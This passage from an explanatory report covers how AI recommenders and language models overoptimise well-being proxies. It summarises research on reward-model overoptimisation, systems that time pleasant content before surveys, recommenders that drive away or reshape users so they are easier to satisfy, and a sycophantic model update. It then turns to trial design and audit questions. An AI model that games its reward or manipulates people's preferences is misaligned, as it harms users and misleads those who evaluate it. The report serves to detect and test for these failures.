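Gao and colleagues then showed experimentally that a trained proxy can do worse than this. The experiment would have needed a huge number of human judgments, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, optimised language models against these smaller models, and used the large one to check the results.

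At first both scores rose. After a while the small model's score was still rising, but the large model's score had started to fall. One of their optimisation methods, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original model (the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence). The number α describes how useful the proxy is at first, and β describes how quickly it goes wrong. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), keeping the best of about 150 answers raises the true score by 1.0, but keeping the best of about 22,000 raises it by only 0.75. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

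Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give an extremely long answer a very high score. A well-being model could fail in the same way. Suppose users who received one or two reassuring sentences reported feeling better than those who received none. The model might then predict that twenty would be better still, although no user had ever received that many.

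Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. But reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, which is a concern for developers who get few follow-up answers. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

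In these experiments, another model's scores were treated as the truth. Gao and colleagues note that the labels people give can also differ from what they want, but their experiments don't cover this. A real well-being proxy has both problems, because the model may mispredict a person's survey answer, and that answer may not reflect how well their life is going.

Later work found no simple fix. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with these methods. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove it and may have made it worse. Another idea is to train several reward models and accept a reply only if they all score it highly, though this can't correct a mistake that all the models share. Aouad,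 El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that such ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it.

Aouad and colleagues also studied how much extra data helps. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best true score a developer could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only 22%.

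Their theory also gives a rule for how hard to optimise. The permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer with few survey answers should change the system only a little. The researchers have not yet tested this rule with human judgments.

Gao and colleagues discuss a partial remedy, which is to collect fresh feedback during training and retrain the reward model on it. If training covers a distance d and the developer retrains the reward model at k evenly spaced points, their formula predicts a gain in the true score of βd log k. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Collecting each round of well-being feedback could also take weeks.

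### Lifting people's mood just before the survey

Suppose an app always asks its well-being question after the fiftieth video of the day. A system rewarded for the answers can learn to show its funniest videos between the forty-fifth and the fiftieth, because the videos just before the question have the largest effect on how people feel when they answer it. The system can learn this without any information about the survey, just from the higher reward that funny videos earn at that point in the day.

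This failure produces a gap between surveys taken in the app and surveys taken later. If answers in the app rise by 0.4 points but a survey texted at a random time the next day shows no change, the system has probably made people feel better only briefly. An assessor can also compare what people see just before the survey with what they see at other times. The company can prevent much of the problem by choosing the survey time at random after the system has chosen the content.

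### Losing the unhappy users

An average can rise because unhappy people leave, which is a form of survivor bias. Suppose an app has 1,000 users. Half rate their well-being at 8 and half at 4, so the average is 6. An update then lowers everyone's well-being by 0.5 points, and 300 of the less happy users quit. The 700 who remain have an average of

(500 × 7.5 + 200 × 3.5) / 700 ≈ 6.4

The company's dashboard shows an improvement of about 0.4 points, although every person is worse off. If the company also surveyed the people who had left and they averaged 3.5, the average for the original 1,000 would be 5.5. Two warning signs are an average that rises while the number of users falls, and a result that reverses when the company counts everyone who was there at the start.

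Such a loss of users can also result from the training method. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can score higher by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. In their simulated news service, people come back more often if the top article interests them and less often if it doesn't. Seeing a topic also increases people's interest in it. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user was left.

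The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it can't show how common they are in real services. It is more useful for showing what strengthened them. When the researchers trained 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, accuracy improved faster, and the user base and people's interests also changed faster. This happened even though each recommender was learning only from its current predictions.

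A company does something similar by hand when it runs several versions for a month and keeps the one with the best figures. It may therefore end up with a version that drives people away, even if the algorithm never plans ahead.

Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the recommenders among separate copies of the service, so that none could benefit from its own earlier effect on users. This worked in two very simple test problems but not in the simulated news service. They could still measure the change in users there by comparing the mix of user types and each type's interests with those at the start. A real company should make the same comparison with a group that still uses the old version, because people's interests also change for other reasons.

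### Changing what people want or expect

A system can also score well by making people easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this with users whose preferences changed according to what they expected to be shown. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, which let a recommender get more engagement.

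The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement at each step, with one that planned ahead. They calculated the value of what users watched according to three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
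|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead scored highest when judged by users' current preferences, because it had shifted those preferences toward ones that were easy to satisfy. A satisfaction survey would probably favour it too, since people would answer according to their current preferences. Judged by the preferences users started with, its choices had slightly negative value. The penalty made users' choices far more valuable by both of the other standards, but about 30% less valuable by current preferences.

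Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which shifting users' preferences would improve the recommender's results, and they caution that this isn't true everywhere. Their method still worked when they replaced the true model of the users with one learned from past choices. A company could therefore try to predict such shifts before it launches a recommender, although real people are more complicated than simulated ones.

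Penalising every shift in preferences also raises a philosophical objection. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences (2022)* argues that some users welcome such shifts, so a system can't separate good ones from bad ones without learning what people want to want. For example, a penalty that kept sending listeners back to pop would fail those who had asked a music service to help them appreciate jazz. Carroll and colleagues don't want to freeze people's preferences either, and treat a large shift as a reason to investigate.

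Expectations can shift as well as preferences. If a companion app gradually teaches people to expect less of their friends, they may report more satisfaction with their social lives while seeing fewer people. Assessors can look for satisfaction that rises while time with friends, sleep or other observed conditions stay the same or get worse. They can also ask people at the start what they hope to get from the product, and later ask them to judge the results against that answer. Another check is to have users rate the same short description of an invented person's life before and after a period of using the product. If that rating rises by half a point, the users' standards have probably changed.

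### Serving the people who are easiest to please

Suppose a coaching app can send 1,000 messages a day. A message raises the weekly mood score of a mildly bored user by 0.3 points and that of a severely lonely user by 0.05. An app that maximises average mood will send every message to the bored users. Nobody is worse off than before, but the lonely users, who most need help, get no messages.

To detect this, assessors can split users by their well-being at the start and report both the gains and the number of messages for each group. They also need a control group, because people who happened to have a bad week at the start will usually score higher the next time whatever the app does. The app has helped low scorers only if they gain more than equally low scorers in the control group.

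### A weight too small to change anything

A company may add a well-being term to its objective without changing how the system ranks options, because the term's weight is tiny or its predictions differ too little between options. A test of people's well-being would then show no effect, and the company might wrongly conclude that well-being goals don't work.

An assessor can test whether the well-being term affects decisions by rerunning a sample of past decisions with the term's weight set to zero, which requires no survey. If the top post changes in only 2 of 1,000 cases, the term has almost no effect. Suppose that changing every top post would raise well-being by 0.1 standard deviations (SD) and that the effect is proportional. Changing 0.2% of them would then raise it by 0.0002 SD, which is too small for any survey to detect.

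### How to run the test

A good test randomly assigns people to the new or the old version before they have seen either. The company should also write down its main outcome and method of analysis in advance. If it tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level and the new version affects none of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant.

The analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, including those who stop using the product. Long trials can lose many people. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the browser extension, but the main analysis covered the 9,386 who completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed, and found that dropout did not differ significantly between the rankers. This is reassuring, but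 such checks can compare people only on what researchers have recorded.

Companies should therefore ask everyone at the start for a second contact address, such as a phone number, and for permission to use it after they leave. If a company can't reach all the leavers, it can follow up a random sample, as it would with people who ignored a survey. A short questionnaire that most leavers answer is more useful than a long one that most ignore.

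To detect slow effects, a company should keep some users on the old version as a long-term holdout group. *Better Feeds* recommends at least 12 months, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2025) adds in its slides that platforms should run such experiments continuously. A company could do this by selecting a new holdout group every year. The comparison has limits because, as Facebook's experience suggests, the holdout group can still see posts that creators wrote to suit the new ranking. The group should also get urgent safety fixes, even though this makes the two versions more alike.

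The test needs a well-being measure that was not used in training. If the system learned from users' reported regret about time spent, the test could use the WHO-5 well-being questionnaire. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update was not independent in this way, because both the training and the trial measured users' approval. A test measure also stops being independent if managers keep choosing whichever version scores best on it.

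Choosing the version with the highest score also exaggerates its benefits. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of its product on 1,000 people each. The best will score about 0.05 SD above the average of the ten by chance alone, which is as large as most real effects of ranking changes. The company should retest the winner on new people, preferably with a questionnaire that the product team hasn't seen.

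Randomly assigning people to groups with different weights on the well-being term can reveal over-optimisation. One group could get no well-being term, another a moderate weight and a third a high weight. If the proxy rises with the weight but the independent measure is highest at the moderate weight, the high weight over-optimises the proxy.

The results should cover each group of users separately, and affected non-users where possible. KGI also wants platforms to measure and report harms to at-risk populations. Each group needs enough people to analyse, so the company may have to recruit extra teenagers or people with poor mental health.

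The company should repeat the test after each major update, because a retrained model may raise the proxy in a new way and people may have changed how they use the product. For small updates, the company can rerun the check with the weight set to zero and monitor the existing holdout group.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining trials with studies of ordinary use and with simulations. Studies of ordinary use can't establish causes, but they cover more people and situations. Simulations can explore dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to them.

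### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually want 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a real effect of the stated size will produce a significant result 80% of the time, and that if there is no effect, a significant result will appear only 5% of the time. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

where δ is the effect in standard deviations. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people. The middle column of the table assumes that answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 points.

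| Effect to detect | In points, from 0 to 10 | Answers needed per group | People to recruit in total if half drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 0.40 | 390 | 1,570 |
| 0.10 SD | 0.20 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.10 | 6,280 | 25,100 |
| 0.02 SD | 0.04 | 39,000 | 157,000 |

An effect of 0.02 SD is tiny for one person. But over 100 million users, it would add up to as much as moving a million people by 2 SD each, so a large platform has good reason to look for it.

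A large platform can also use a smaller holdout group than the table suggests. If nearly everyone else is on the new version and the company surveys very many of them, almost all the uncertainty comes from the holdout group, which then needs only about half as many answers, or roughly 20,000 for an effect of 0.02 SD. More answers reduce random error but not survivor bias. If unhappy people leave one version more often, the estimate will be wrong even if the company surveys a million remaining users.

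### What small developers can do

Suppose a developer splits 1,000 users into two equal groups and all of them answer. The test has 80% power only for effects of about 0.18 SD or more, but ranking changes usually move well-being by less than 0.05 SD. Even if the test finds a difference of zero, the margin of error is ±0.12 SD, so the product could be lowering well-being by more than most ranking changes would raise it. The developer should report this margin instead of saying the test found no harm.

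A significant result would also be misleading, because an estimated improvement would have to be at least 0.12 SD to reach significance. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, any such estimate would be more than twice the true size. Significant results from small trials therefore tend to be overestimates.

Small developers can run a test with fewer people by measuring well-being beforehand and adjusting for it. If people's scores before and after correlate at 0.7, detecting a difference of 0.10 SD takes about 800 people per group instead of 1,570. Developers can also use a narrower measure. In the earlier invented example of a video app, a redesign changed regret by 0.13 SD and life satisfaction by 0.025 SD. Detecting the change in regret would take about 930 people per group, compared with about 25,000 for life satisfaction.

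Several developers could also test the same change together. Thirteen developers with 1,000 users each would have enough people to detect an effect of 0.05 SD. A developer who can't join one of these trials can rely on changes that larger trials have already tested, check whether unhappy users are leaving, and interview some who do. Ten interviews can't measure an average effect, but they might reveal that a daily reminder makes people feel guilty. The developer could then remove the reminder without waiting for a trial.

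### What an outside assessor should ask

An assessor who sees only a rising score can't tell an improvement from any of the failures above. The table lists questions that would help tell them apart, and the documents that could contain the answers.

| Question | Documents to request |
|---|---|
| What does the system maximise, and how much does the well-being term change its decisions? | The full objective with its weights and units; results of rerunning past decisions with the weight at zero |
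| What evidence shows that improving the proxy improves well-being? | Experiments that measured both, including any that found no effect |
| Did the company choose its outcomes before it saw the results? | A dated analysis plan; a list of all the experiments it ran, including failed ones |
| What happened to people who left? | Numbers for each group from assignment to final survey; answers from leavers |
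| Who had seen the test questionnaire? | The questionnaire; records of its use in training and in choosing versions |
| How large a harm could the test have missed? | The sample-size calculation; margins of error for every main result |
| Which people did worse? | Results by group and by starting well-being, with the size of each group |
| Has the product changed who uses it or what they want? | Yearly comparisons with the holdout group; users' goals when they joined |
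| What happens when well-being and business figures conflict? | The metrics used to judge product teams; records of launches that the company delayed or cancelled |
| Has the company repeated the test since the last major update? | The release history, with a test date for each version |

It is also informative if a company can't provide one of these documents. For example, a company with no record of who left can't rule out survivor bias, even if its average looks good.

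Companies may also refuse to share the information they have. In the United States, a 2024 Minnesota law requires social media platforms to disclose how they weigh content quality and users' stated preferences against engagement. According to Moehring and colleagues, platforms must also disclose every product experiment on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. But such laws can be challenged in court, and a federal appeals court found that California's law on disclosing content-moderation policies probably violates the constitutional right to free speech.

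Outside researchers can collect some evidence without the platform's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds (2024)* explains how to build a browser extension like the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which captures a volunteer's feed, reorders the posts and puts them back on the page. This lets researchers test alternatives to the platform's ranking, but they usually can't see the posts that the platform considered and didn't show, so they can't reconstruct what its own well-being term does.
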